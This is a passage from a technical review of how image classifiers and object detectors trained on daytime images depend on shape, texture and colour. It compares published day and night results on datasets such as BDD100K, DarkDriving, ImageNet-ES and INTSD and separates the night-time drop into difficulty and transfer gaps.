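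Twenty people and a range of networks then classified 800 photographs from 16 classes. This time, people chose from a list of class names without icons and could answer "not clear". The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | No global shape | No local shape | No texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
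| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy without texture and 83% without global shape, but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network depends mainly on local shape. With a newer training recipe, the same architecture kept 62% without local shape, and ConvNeXtV2, a more recent convolutional network, kept 65%. CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text, came closest to people. Newer training did not always help, since the small network MobileNetV3 kept only 22%.

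Some of the loss from shuffling comes from the visible borders between tiles. With an eight-by-eight grid, drawing the borders on an intact image reduced the standard ResNet-50 to 54%, and shuffling the tiles reduced it to 7%. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% with the borders alone and 35% after shuffling. The newer recipes also include training on images with pasted or erased patches, so part of their advantage may be familiarity with cut-up images.

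Texture mattered more when the classes were finer. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept on average 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of classes. Among the exceptions, the model still recognised zebras and stone walls unusually well after the shuffling, and it relied heavily on texture to recognise Chesapeake Bay retrievers and stingrays.

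The two studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues treat some contours, such as those of crowded bottles, as texture, while Burgert and colleagues would count them as shape. Both sets of results fit a standard network that relies on small details and makes little use of the whole outline. The studies differ over whether those details are mostly surface patterns or the contours of parts, which matters at night because surface patterns usually fade before contours do.

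### Colour, and the kind of image

Removing colour reduced the accuracy of the networks in the table only slightly, but the 16 classes were broad, such as "bird" and "truck". In *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020) found much larger drops when a network had to tell bird species apart. They tested an 18-layer ResNet on greyscale images and on images with swapped colour channels, in which a red object appears in another colour.

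| Test images | Training | Original colours | Greyscale | Wrong colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | From scratch | 61.4 | 12.4 | 6.0 |
| 200 bird species | Pretrained on ImageNet | 77.4 | 31.0 | 17.6 |
| 200 bird species | Pretrained, with random colour changes | 75.1 | 38.9 | 34.1 |
| 10 broad classes | From scratch | 70.3 | 64.1 | 52.5 |
| 10 broad classes | Pretrained on ImageNet | 88.1 | 80.6 | 73.5 |

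Wrong colours hurt performance more than missing colours in every row. This supports the earlier suspicion that a greyscale test understates the loss caused by colour changes at night. Pretraining and random colour changes during training both made the network less dependent on colour.

Burgert and colleagues applied their filters to a ResNet-50 trained on five datasets each of ordinary photographs, medical images, and aerial and satellite images, and found similar variation between the three kinds. On ordinary photographs, disrupting shape did the most harm and removing texture or colour did little. Results on medical images were more mixed, but removing colour reduced performance substantially on most datasets, probably because colour helps to identify stained tissue and skin conditions. On aerial and satellite images, removing texture greatly reduced performance on all five datasets, and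 removing colour also hurt. Fields and residential areas have no characteristic outline, so a network has to identify them by their surface.

How much a day-trained model relies on a cue therefore depends partly on its task. A road detector that separates cars from pedestrians has a task similar to separating the broad classes. A wildlife model that separates similar species has a task closer to separating the birds, so it should lose more accuracy when an infrared camera removes colour.

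### Preferring a cue and needing it

A simple invented model shows how a network can prefer texture to shape without needing texture. The model gives each class points for the evidence in an image and chooses the class with the most. Cat fur is worth three points for "cat" and a cat's shape is worth two. If we replace the fur with elephant skin, which is worth three points for "elephant", the model answers "elephant". It always follows texture when texture and shape conflict, so its shape bias is zero. If we instead smooth the fur away, "cat" has two points and no other class has any, so the model still answers correctly.

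Shape, texture and colour carry partly redundant information in real images. In *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*, Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022) trained three networks, one on depth maps of the object, one on greyscale patches from inside it, and one on scrambled images that preserved only colour. On 12 classes chosen for their distinctive shapes, the three networks combined were 95% accurate. Accuracy fell to 86% without the shape network, 92% without the texture network and 89% without the colour network. Even for these classes, texture and colour could replace most of what shape contributed.

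A dim photograph of a cat is like the smoothed image, because the fur fades but no conflicting texture, such as elephant skin, replaces it. A model that relies mainly on texture can then use shape instead, if it has learned to use shape at all. Retained accuracy measures this ability directly, whereas shape bias doesn't measure it.

Laboratory filters only partly reproduce the effects of night. Noise and coloured lamps can add misleading evidence to a night image, whereas a bilateral filter smooths surfaces. Night also weakens several cues at once. When Burgert and colleagues removed two cues together, pretrained networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and lost nearly all their accuracy with only colour. A night image that keeps its contours should therefore remain fairly easy for such a network.

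### Whether shape bias predicts accuracy on changed images

If networks fail on unfamiliar images mainly because they rely on texture, training that reduces texture bias should help with many kinds of change. *BiasBed* (Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary training with seven methods meant to reduce texture bias, using several runs of each. It tested the networks on altered images, such as silhouettes and sketches, and on collections of difficult pictures.

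Training on stylised images produced the largest changes. Accuracy rose from 22.2% to 53.7% in naming the shape in cue-conflict images, and from 22.6% to 58.4% on edge drawings. But it fell from 73.8% to 55.9% on ordinary ImageNet pictures, and from 2.0% to 0.8% on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are very hard for classifiers. The method helped most on images that had lost their normal texture, and did not help with difficult photographs in general.

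The researchers then ranked the methods on each test set and checked whether the differences in average rank could be due to chance. After they excluded test sets made the same way as some method's training images, no method was significantly better than ordinary training. The smallest p-value was 0.24, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Kalischek and colleagues stress that this does not prove the methods are equally good. Their test used few datasets, and it compared ranks, so a lead of 36 points counted the same as a lead of one. The study is also only indirect evidence on whether shape bias predicts accuracy, because it compared training methods and did not calculate how closely each network's shape bias tracked its accuracy.

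In the researchers' tests, accuracy on unfamiliar images varied widely during training, even when accuracy on ordinary images was stable. On edge drawings, the ordinary network scored 32.6% when they used the test results to pick the best point in training, and 22.6% when they used ordinary images. A study that chooses its day-trained model by its night score could similarly understate how much accuracy the model loses at night.

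The corruption tests by Geirhos and colleagues also show that how much shape helps depends on how the image is corrupted. The table gives error scores, so lower is better.

| Change to the image | Ordinary training | Stylised training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 81.6 | 73.3 | 66.8 |
| Contrast | 71.4 | 63.6 | 66.4 |
| Motion blur | 78.0 | 79.7 | 69.4 |
| Defocus blur | 74.7 | 88.8 | 69.6 |
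| Brightness | 56.6 | 79.0 | 57.8 |

The network with the 81% shape bias was more robust to noise and changed contrast, but less robust to blur and changed brightness. Night photographs combine all of these, so a higher shape bias could raise or lower accuracy at night. Finding out which requires testing stylised training on real night images.

Using a collection of toy vehicles, Ge and colleagues found that shape contributed most to recognising boats, while colour contributed most to recognising military vehicles, which were always green. Darkness would affect those classes differently even within one model, so a single shape-bias figure for the whole model may be a poor predictor of its accuracy at night. Ge and colleagues did not test altered images, however, so their work can't show whether shape bias predicts that accuracy.

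### What each account predicts for night images

If texture is essential, a day-trained model should start to fail as soon as surface detail fades, even on large objects with clear outlines. If local shape is essential, it should fail mainly where fine contours disappear, as they do on distant objects, in motion blur and where a dark object meets a dark background.

| Object in the night image | If texture is essential | If local shape is essential |
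|---|---|---|
| Large and brightly lit | Small loss | Small loss |
| Large and dim, with its parts still visible | Large loss | Small loss |
| Animal close to an infrared camera, with sharp contours but altered fur pattern | Large loss | Small loss |
| Small, distant or blurred by motion | Large loss | Large loss |

The second and third rows distinguish between the two accounts. These objects correspond to about 100 photons per pixel in the earlier photon noise example. In much darker areas, failure is consistent with either account.

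The suppression results also allow a rough estimate of how much accuracy is lost at night. The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy without texture and 92% without colour. If the two losses are independent, it should keep 0.80 × 0.92, or about 74%, when a night image removes both cues but preserves the contours. Where local shape is lost too, it should keep no more than 28%. If a fifth of the objects in a night collection have lost their fine contours, the network should keep 0.8 × 74% + 0.2 × 28%, or about 65% of its daytime accuracy. The same calculation for the ResNet-50 with newer training gives about 78%. If the local-shape account is right, newer training should therefore reduce the loss at night even when it includes no night images.

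These percentages apply to classifying single objects in photographs and can't be converted directly into detection scores. They also don't account for shifted activations. The cue-conflict results don't support a similar estimate, because a shape bias of 22% doesn't indicate how much accuracy would remain without texture.

An average score can't distinguish the accounts either. A network that lost 35% of its accuracy on every object because it needed texture would have about the same average as one that lost 26% on four fifths of the objects and 72% on the remaining fifth, which lacked fine contours. To tell the accounts apart, researchers need night results broken down by object size, blur, local brightness and class. Class matters because recognising a zebra depends on different cues from recognising a van.

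## The same scene photographed or rendered by day and by night

To tell whether lost texture or lost contours cause a night-time loss, researchers need to know what happened to each object after dark. Aligned pairs come closest to showing this. The objects, their positions and the viewpoint stay the same, and only the light and the camera's response to it change, so different content can't explain a lower night score. Suppose a detector finds 80 of 100 parked cars by day and 55 of them at night. Unrelated day and night images would give researchers only two averages to compare, but aligned pairs let them identify the cars the detector missed only at night (at least 25), check how large and well lit each one was, and see whether its outline is still visible.

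Matching day and night images of the same scene are hard to collect outdoors. Dark Zurich, a driving dataset, pairs its images by GPS, which leaves position errors of several metres, and the traffic differs between the two drives.

### A car that repeats its own route

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DarkDriving*, avoided both problems by using a closed 69-acre test field at Chang'an University. They drove a car along each route by hand at about nine miles per hour and recorded its positions and speeds. The car then steered itself along the same route by day and again at night, matching laser scans of its surroundings to a detailed map. A program paired each day image with the night image taken from the nearest position and kept the pair if the positions were within 5 cm of each other. Four people then removed pairs with larger errors or with a moving object in only one image, which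 reduced the set from 13,811 pairs to 9,538.

Judging by the camera's resolution and field of view, a sideways error of 5 cm would shift a car 10 metres away by about 16 pixels. That car would be nearly 600 pixels wide, so the error would hardly affect box scores, though it would spoil a pixel-by-pixel comparison.

The other cars stayed parked in fixed places. The researchers created 12 lighting conditions by switching on street lamps on one side of the road, both sides or neither, and by changing the lights on the parked cars. A parked car could gain a new cue at night, such as a lit headlight. The camera took six images a second at night instead of ten, to allow longer exposures, and the low speed limited motion blur. Images taken in ordinary night traffic would be blurrier. Cars are the only labelled class, so the dataset can't show whether darkness affects cars and pedestrians differently.

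Wang and colleagues tested two versions of a YOLO detector on the unaltered night images and on copies brightened by six enhancement programs. One version had been pretrained only on COCO. The other had also been fine-tuned, or trained further, on DarkDriving's daytime images. Two of the enhancement programs, CLIP-LIT and EnlightenGAN, learn without paired images, and the other four were trained on DarkDriving's day and night pairs. The table gives AP50 for cars.

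| Night images | Pretrained only | Fine-tuned on day images |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.316 | 0.166 |
| CLIP-LIT | 0.309 | 0.183 |
| EnlightenGAN | 0.291 | 0.093 |
| LLFormer | 0.161 | 0.167 |
| Retinexformer | 0.173 | 0.215 |
| LightTheNight | 0.227 | 0.141 |
| SNR-Aware | 0.363 | 0.550 |

Fine-tuning on daytime images from the same drives nearly halved accuracy on the unaltered night images. If it had mainly taught the detector the shape of the parked cars, it should have helped at night, because their shape was the same. The detector may instead have learned to rely on something that darkness changes, such as paint, road surface or the look of particular places. But training on a few thousand similar images can also make a network forget some of what it learned from a more varied collection, and it fits the network's activations more closely to daylight. Either effect could lower the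 night score even if the detector relied no more on texture than before.

The study gives no daytime score for either detector, so the raw drop from day to night can't be calculated. The pretrained detector's 0.316 might be far below its daytime score, or close to it if, for instance, many of the labelled cars are distant and hard to detect even by day. The study also has no night-trained detector for comparison, although one could be trained on the labelled night images in the training set.

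Most strikingly, brightening the night images with SNR-Aware raised the fine-tuned detector's score from 0.166 to 0.550. Wang and colleagues conclude that enhancement trained on paired images can bridge the gap between day and night. The rise also suggests that the night images still contained usable information about the cars.

However, an enhancer can add information from its training images. The researchers randomly split the images from each pair of drives into training and test sets. At nine miles per hour, the car moves about 0.7 metres between night images, so many test images probably have a near-duplicate in the training set, with the same parked cars in the same places. An enhancer that recognised a place by its street lamps could fill in a car from a daytime training image of that place, even if the car was almost invisible in the night image. The fine-tuned detector was also trained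 on daytime images of the same places, so it too could have learned where cars were likely to be.

The pretrained detector, which had not trained on these places, gained only 0.047 from the same enhanced images. If SNR-Aware had made the cars clearly visible, by whatever means, this detector should have found many more of them, unless it also does poorly on these scenes by day. If its daytime score were about 0.4, enhancement would have recovered more than half of the drop from day to night, but if it were 0.8, enhancement would have recovered very little.

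LLFormer and Retinexformer had the same opportunity to learn the places, but neither helped the fine-tuned detector nearly as much, so familiarity with the places is not enough on its own. Their images resembled the daytime photographs much more closely than the unaltered night images did, yet the pretrained detector scored only about half as well on them. On MUSIQ, an automatic rating of picture quality that doesn't require a reference image, LLFormer's images scored 27 and Retinexformer's 33, compared with 48 for the unaltered night images and 58 for SNR-Aware's. The two programs probably smoothed away fine detail as they brightened the picture, which would explain the low scores. If so, the detector depended more on fine detail than on daytime brightness, though that detail could be either texture or the contours of small parts.

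Wang and colleagues also tested SNR-Aware on nuScenes, a dataset of drives on public roads, after adapting it with artificially darkened daytime images. The task was 3D detection, which includes estimating each object's position in space. At night, a camera-only detector trained on daytime images improved from 0.134 to 0.148, and one that also used radar improved from 0.435 to 0.481. These gains are much smaller than the gain of 0.384 on the test field, as one would expect if familiar places accounted for much of that improvement. The comparison is loose, because the task was harder and the researchers enhanced only one of the six camera views. Testing on complete routes that neither the enhancer nor the detector had seen would give a clearer answer, and DarkDriving has enough routes for this.

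### Simulated nights without noise or glare

Kennerley and colleagues trained two Faster R-CNN detectors on SHIFT, a simulated driving dataset, one on day images and the other on night images, all in clear weather. They tested both on night images. The table gives average precision, and the last column is the transfer gap.

| Class | Day-trained | Night-trained | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classes | 41.6 | 47.0 | 5.4 |
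| People | 40.4 | 49.7 | 9.3 |
| Cars | 44.5 | 51.5 | 7.0 |
| Trucks | 49.9 | 56.0 | 6.1 |
| Bicycles | 46.7 | 52.4 | 5.7 |
| Motorcycles | 14.3 | 19.2 | 4.9 |
| Buses | 53.7 | 53.6 | −0.1 |

The overall gap on SHIFT is close to the 5.1 points that the same researchers found on real night images from BDD100K. But they point out that SHIFT's night images lack the blur, noise and glare of real ones. These effects, including noise that hides texture, therefore can't explain SHIFT's gap of about five points. Shifted activations, altered colours and differences in content between the day and night images are more likely causes.

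The similar averages may also be a coincidence. The gap for cars is 7.0 points in both datasets, but the gap for people is 9.3 points on SHIFT and 2.1 on BDD100K, and the gap for buses is −0.1 on SHIFT and 7.3 on BDD100K. Kennerley and colleagues report no daytime scores on SHIFT, so the raw drop and the difficulty gap are unknown here too. Their adaptation method also adds artificial glare, noise and blur to the daytime training images. It scored 49.1 on SHIFT, beating the night-trained detector as it did on BDD100K.

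*SHIFT* (2022) acknowledges that simulators are still far from a perfect representation of the real world, but reports that conclusions drawn from its simulated dataset also held on real datasets. This is easier to accept for comparisons between training methods than for questions about texture, because a simulator's surfaces are artificial and a detector may learn to use them differently from real paint or cloth.

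### Changing the camera settings while the scene stays the same

In an aligned pair of real photographs, the camera's settings change along with the light. Most cameras set their own exposure, usually to produce a picture that looks good to people. To find out how much these settings matter, some researchers have photographed the same objects many times while controlling the lamps and the camera separately.

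Wu and Tsotsos (2017), in *Active Control of Camera Parameters for Object Detection Algorithms*, photographed a bicycle, a bottle, a chair, a potted plant and a television monitor at seven light levels, from 50 to 3,200 lux. They used 64 combinations of shutter speed and gain at each level, which gave 2,240 images. The lowest level, 50 lux, is roughly that of a dim living room and brighter than most street lighting, so the study covers low indoor light but not a dark road.

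In tests, four detectors of the period each worked with only some camera settings at any given light level. They did better with longer exposures and higher gain in dim light, and with shorter exposures and lower gain in bright light. The camera's automatic exposure was not always a good choice. In one dim scene, it overexposed the area around the object and added noise, and a detector that had succeeded with other settings failed.

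The study also compared automatic exposure with a method that chose settings based on each detector's past performance at that light level. The figures below are for the middle value of the method's one adjustable parameter, which the researchers considered decent overall.

| Detector | Automatic exposure | Chosen settings |
|---|---|---|
| Deformable part model | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Bag of words | 0.38 | 0.51 |
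| R-CNN | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| SPP-net | 0.63 | 0.69 |

R-CNN and SPP-net are neural networks. The deformable part model is an older design that represents an object by the directions of its edges and the arrangement of its parts, so it depends on shape. It worked across the widest range of settings and clearly outperformed both networks in low light, although they had higher averages under automatic exposure. This is some of the most direct evidence that a contour-based detector works better in dim light.

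Its robustness may simply come from its edge features, which are fairly insensitive to overall brightness. But the bag-of-words detector also used such features, recorded their positions in the image only coarsely, and tolerated a narrower range of settings. The arrangement of parts may therefore have helped, although the two designs differ in other ways and five objects are too few to be sure.

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment on a much larger scale in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed them with the ceiling lamps on and off, using many combinations of shutter speed, aperture and ISO, the camera's sensitivity setting. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 photographs. A standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 86.3% of the original pictures, 32.2%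 of the photographs taken with automatic exposure and 80.1% of those taken with the best manual setting.

Switching off the lamps had much less effect. The network's accuracy fell from 34.4% to 30.0% with automatic exposure, but only from 79.0% to 78.5% when averaged over the five best manual settings. Good settings therefore removed nearly all of the loss caused by the darker room. But a screen produces its own light, as the researchers acknowledge, so these results apply more to illuminated objects such as traffic lights than to a pedestrian in dark clothing.

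To test objects that emit no light, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, photographed printed pictures under six combinations of two lamps, excluding complete darkness. They compared automatic exposure with a method that takes 27 photographs at different settings and keeps the one the network classifies most confidently. ResNet-50 scored 17.6% with automatic exposure and 43.3% with the chosen photographs. The average over 12 networks rose from 34.2% to 59.8%. The networks often did best with photographs that looked too dark or too bright to people, so an image that people can't make out may still contain enough information for a network.

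The researchers also recalculated each network's activation averages from the photographs taken with automatic exposure, much as Lengyel and colleagues had done with night photographs. The better of two versions of this correction raised a small ResNet's accuracy from 13.1% to 20.0%, but lowered another small network's from 19.9% to 17.5%. Choosing better camera settings raised the same two networks to 34.6% and 39.6%. Shifted activation averages therefore seem to explain only a small part of the loss on these photographs.

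*Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports CLIP's accuracy on printed pictures under six lighting conditions. Accuracy ranged from 34.9% to 39.4% with automatic exposure, and from 58.8% to 63.3% with settings chosen by confidence. Lighting therefore changed accuracy by up to 4.5 points in both cases, while the choice of settings changed it by more than 20. Both ranges are far below CLIP's 87.6% on the original pictures, but the light does not account for all of that loss, because printing and rephotographing a picture also degrade it.

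Some of the adaptation methods in the study average a network's predictions over several altered copies of the same photograph. Varying the brightness, hue and saturation of those copies did not make up for a poor exposure, and accuracy fell slightly for most methods. Im and colleagues argue that later processing often can't compensate for light the camera did not measure.

Their results for shutter speed support this. The available settings included exposures of a quarter, a sixtieth and a thousandth of a second. When the confidence method could choose only from the 18 quickest settings, which excluded every quarter-second exposure, accuracy on the printed pictures was 54.4%, compared with 63.3% when the 18 settings were drawn from the whole range. For pictures on a bright screen, the restriction made almost no difference (85.0% and 84.6%).

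The printed pictures needed the extra light from a long exposure, which blurs the image if anything moves. An object crossing the frame at 300 pixels per second would smear over 75 pixels in a quarter of a second. Night images from a camera on a moving car will therefore be either noisy or blurred.

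## Road images taken at night

Images from ordinary traffic are less controlled than those from a test field, but they are far more numerous and show the streets on which detectors have to work. The fullest comparison of daytime and night-time training on such images comes from Pavlitska and colleagues, who wanted to combine a day-trained and a night-trained detector into one system. They trained several YOLO detectors on either day or night images from BDD100K, using the same number of images in each case, and tested every detector on 3,929 day images and 3,929 night images. Their results include every score needed to split a raw drop into a difficulty gap and a transfer gap.

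### Splitting the drop

After training on daytime images, the largest detector, YOLOv7x with COCO pretraining, scored a mean AP50 of 60.47 on day images and 50.40 on night images, a raw drop of 10.07 points. After training on night images, it scored 54.79 on night images. The difficulty gap is therefore 60.47 − 54.79 = 5.68 points, and the transfer gap is 54.79 − 50.40 = 4.39 points. The table shows the same calculation for all eight combinations of detector and pretraining. Its scores are also mean AP50, and its sizes are in millions of parameters, the weights that training adjusts.

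| Detector | Size | COCO pretraining | Day-trained, by day | Day-trained, at night | Night-trained, at night | Difficulty gap | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv7-tiny | 6 | No | 46.53 | 34.92 | 43.20 | 3.33 | 8.28 |
| YOLOv9-S | 7 | Yes | 51.15 | 40.00 | 46.28 | 4.87 | 6.28 |
| YOLOv9c | 25 | No | 56.03 | 45.74 | 50.52 | 5.51 | 4.78 |
| YOLOv9c | 25 | Yes | 56.95 | 49.70 | 52.07 | 4.88 | 2.37 |
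| YOLOv9-E | 57 | Yes | 59.48 | 51.23 | 53.35 | 6.13 | 2.12 |
| YOLOv7 | 64 | Yes | 60.07 | 49.46 | 54.42 | 5.65 | 4.96 |
| YOLOv7x | 71 | No | 59.49 | 49.28 | 53.34 | 6.15 | 4.06 |
| YOLOv7x | 71 | Yes | 60.47 | 50.40 | 54.79 | 5.68 | 4.39 |

The raw drops are between 7 and 12 points. The transfer gap makes up about a quarter of the drop for YOLOv9-E but about 70% for YOLOv7-tiny.

The two smallest detectors have the largest transfer gaps. Among the pretrained YOLOv9 models, the gap shrinks from 6.28 to 2.12 points as the size grows from 7 to 57 million parameters. A small network may have the capacity to learn only the cues that work best by day, while a larger one can also learn cues that add little by day but still work at night. In laboratory tests by Burgert and colleagues, the small network MobileNetV3 likewise lost the most accuracy, whichever cue they removed. Other factors also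 matter, since the pretrained YOLOv9c has a smaller gap than YOLOv7x at about a third of the size.

COCO pretraining made little difference to YOLOv7x's gap but halved YOLOv9c's. It raised the day-trained YOLOv9c's score by 0.9 points on day images and 4.0 on night images. COCO contains some night photographs and a wide variety of objects, and either could explain the improvement. A small gap in a pretrained detector is therefore weaker evidence of what the detector learned from daytime road images. Pavlitska and colleagues give one score for each detector and no measure of variation between training runs, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

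They also used BDD100K's published time-of-day tags. Errors in those tags made Čech's gap look smaller than it was, so the transfer gaps in the table are probably too small as well.

Even the weakest day-trained detector reached 81% of its night-trained counterpart's score on night images, and the best reached 96%. The detectors therefore seem to learn most of what they need for night images from daytime ones. They may be relying on shape, or on other cues that remain visible at night, such as tail lights.

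### Training at night and testing by day

After training on night images, the pretrained YOLOv7x scored 51.26 on day images, 9.21 points below its day-trained counterpart. This reverse gap is about twice the model's transfer gap of 4.39 points, and the reverse gap is the larger of the two for every detector. These results don't fit the expectation that night-time training teaches a detector to rely on shape, because night images have less visible texture and less reliable colour. Such a detector should also do well on day images, since objects keep their shape by day.

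Pavlitska and colleagues also trained a copy of each detector on both sets of images together. The last two columns below show how that copy's score differs from the score of the detector trained on one set alone.

| Detector | COCO pretraining | Night-trained, by day | Reverse gap | Day score after adding night images | Night score after adding day images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv7-tiny | No | 32.62 | 13.91 | −0.14 | +2.60 |
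| YOLOv9-S | Yes | 38.76 | 12.39 | +0.28 | +3.98 |
| YOLOv9c | No | 44.99 | 11.04 | +0.65 | +2.97 |
| YOLOv9c | Yes | 47.22 | 9.73 | −0.12 | +2.31 |
| YOLOv9-E | Yes | 50.28 | 9.20 | −0.32 | +2.67 |
| YOLOv7 | Yes | 49.16 | 10.91 | −0.39 | +2.09 |
| YOLOv7x | No | 48.34 | 11.15 | +0.30 | +2.72 |
| YOLOv7x | Yes | 51.26 | 9.21 | +0.35 | +2.29 |

Adding day images in training improved every detector at night, but adding night images made almost no difference by day. If detectors learned shape better from night images than from day images, adding night images should have helped by day too.

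Night-trained detectors may also have had fewer objects to learn from, so this doesn't prove that they ignore shape. *Robust Object Detection via Instance-Level Temporal Cycle Confusion* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) lists 1.82 million labelled boxes in 757 daytime training clips from BDD100K and 895,000 in 564 night clips. With 204 frames per clip, that is about 11.8 boxes per frame by day and 7.8 at night. If the still images have a similar imbalance, a night-trained detector gets fewer examples from the same number of images, which would make the reverse gap too large and the transfer gap too small.

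The shortage is probably worst for pedestrians, who are much rarer in BDD100K's night images. This may help explain why Kennerley and colleagues found a much smaller transfer gap for people than for cars on BDD100K. Their night-trained detector may have had too few people in its training data to be a strong reference.

Another possibility is that night-trained detectors learn to find vehicles by their lamps, most of which are off by day. The day-trained detector also has an advantage on day images because it has learned to use daytime texture and colour. If this advantage explains a large reverse gap, the gap would show that these cues are useful by day, even if the night-trained detector uses shape well. Removing day images until both training sets have the same number of labelled objects in each class would test the first explanation but not the other two.

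Pavlitska and colleagues also compared the boxes that the two detectors produced. On average, the detectors fully agreed on 14.8 boxes per night image, while the day-trained detector added 3.9 of its own and the night-trained one added 3.3. The day-trained detector produced slightly more boxes at night but scored lower, which suggests that false alarms contribute to its lower score. False alarms, such as mistaking a reflection for a headlight, are a separate problem from failing to detect a car whose paint looks grey.

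The combined system includes a small network, called a gate, that sets how much weight each detector gets. Without any labels for time of day, the gate learned to give more weight to the day-trained detector on day images and to the night-trained one on night images. The gate receives the output of the last layer of each detector's feature extractor, so these late features must still differ between day and night. They would differ much less if they recorded only the shapes of objects, although the different mix of objects and streets in the day and night images could also help the gate.

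### Results by class from BDD100K's videos

Wang, Huang and colleagues tested both directions five years earlier with a Faster R-CNN detector on BDD100K's videos. The table gives average precision over the stricter range of overlap thresholds and the number of labelled boxes in each test set.

| Class | Day-trained, at night | Night boxes | Night-trained, by day | Day boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
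| People | 30.6 | 12,606 | 29.6 | 41,886 |
| Riders | 13.2 | 737 | 12.9 | 1,695 |
| Cars | 41.4 | 107,531 | 46.6 | 200,372 |
| Buses | 14.4 | 1,760 | 22.1 | 6,110 |
| Trucks | 23.4 | 4,033 | 16.8 | 21,274 |
| Bicycles | 11.5 | 846 | 14.0 | 3,047 |
| Motorcycles | 8.4 | 130 | 11.0 | 770 |
| Trains | 0.0 | 63 | 0.0 | 245 |
| Mean | 17.8 | | 19.1 | |

Here the night-trained detector seems to have been less affected by the change. But the study doesn't report how each detector performed under the conditions it was trained for, so neither gap can be calculated. The pretrained YOLOv7x also scored slightly higher when trained at night and tested by day than the other way round, even though its reverse gap was about twice its transfer gap. Day images are easier, which raises the scores of night-trained detectors tested on them.

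The differences between vehicle classes are hard to interpret. The night set has fewer than 204 motorcycle boxes, so a single motorcycle that stayed in view for a whole 204-frame clip could account for all of them. Nine buses could likewise account for all the bus boxes. Only people and cars appear often enough for much confidence in their scores.

The researchers also tried to make the day-trained detector more robust by giving it a second task during training. In one version, the network had to work out the arrangement of four shuffled tiles cut from each image. This should encourage it to learn layout, but the night score fell slightly, from 17.8 to 17.5. Training the network to predict how far an image had been rotated raised the score to 18.6. The researchers' own task, which was to match each object with very different objects in a neighbouring frame, raised it to 19.1. They hoped this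 would teach the network the structure that objects share. The tile result is only weak evidence about shape, because a quarter of a street image shows the layout of the scene more than the outline of any one object.

### Traffic signs

Traffic signs should be a harder test for a model that relies on shape alone, because many have the same outline and differ only in colour, a small symbol or a number. *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (Mishra and Lone, November 2025) introduced INTSD, a collection of 11,016 images from six districts of India. About 10,000 are night images, and 6,004 of those contain signs. The annotators discarded frames in which glare or blur made every sign unrecognisable, so most of the labelled signs should be identifiable.

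Mishra and Lone trained some models on daytime images from an earlier Indian dataset, some on those images plus an equal number from INTSD, and others on INTSD's night images alone. They tested each model on night images containing eight sign classes that the two datasets share. To score classification separately from detection, they gave the classifiers images cropped to the true bounding boxes.

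| Task and model | Day only | Day and night | Night only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, YOLO-TS (mean AP50) | 5.3 | 91.8 | 92.1 |
| Detection, LENS-Net (mean AP50) | 5.9 | 94.3 | 93.8 |
| Classification, earlier Indian sign model (accuracy) | 71.6 | 92.5 | 96.4 |
| Classification, YOLO-TS (accuracy) | 71.8 | 93.9 | 96.9 |
| Classification, LENS-Net (accuracy) | 83.7 | 89.0 | 93.0 |

The day-trained models could still identify most signs when given their locations, but they could find hardly any on their own. This is surprising if darkness is the main cause of the failures. Finding a sign depends largely on its outline and its contrast with the background, while identifying it depends on the fine detail that darkness should erase first. Most signs are also reflective, so headlights light them up well.

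A change of dataset could explain much of the detection failure. The day and night images come from different collections, whose cameras, typical sign sizes and labelling rules may differ. In the video study by Wang, Huang and colleagues, a detector trained on images from the front-left camera of Waymo's cars scored 10.1 on people in BDD100K's night videos, compared with 30.6 for one trained on BDD100K's own daytime videos. Both were tested on the same night images, so the 20-point difference must come mostly from their training images.

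Mishra and Lone conclude that daytime images alone can't teach a model to handle low light, glare and noise. INTSD also includes 1,012 day images of the same routes, which they could use to test this better. If a day-trained detector did well on those images, its failure at night would be due to darkness, but if it scored close to 5 there too, the cause would be the change of dataset.

The night-trained scores may also be too high. INTSD contains repeated images of the same physical signs, and the researchers split it into five parts, each with the same mix of classes. Unless they also kept all images of each sign in one part, a model could be tested on signs that were also in its training data.

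The classification results are more useful because the models were given cropped signs and did not have to find them. Two of the classifiers scored about 25 points lower when trained on daytime images than when trained on night-time images, but LENS-Net scored only 9 points lower. LENS-Net, Mishra and Lone's own model, estimates a sign's shape and colour separately and combines these estimates with features from CLIP. Mishra and Lone attribute its smaller drop to the way it uses these attributes. CLIP's broad pretraining could be just as important, and it means that LENS-Net had not learned only from daytime images. A greyscale test, or a list of which signs the models confused, would help show whether the other classifiers failed because of colour or small symbols.

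### Reporting which objects are present

The slightly higher accuracy outside daytime in the WILDS test doesn't conflict with the losses on BDD100K described above. Koh and colleagues trained their network on 64,993 images, about half of them taken outside daytime, so the test doesn't measure how well a network trained only on daytime images works at other times.

The task was also easier than detection because the network only had to report which classes were present. On a street with ten parked cars, recognising one was enough for a correct answer, while a detector would lose recall for each car it missed. High accuracy was easy to reach for rare classes such as motorcycles, since "absent" was nearly always the right answer.

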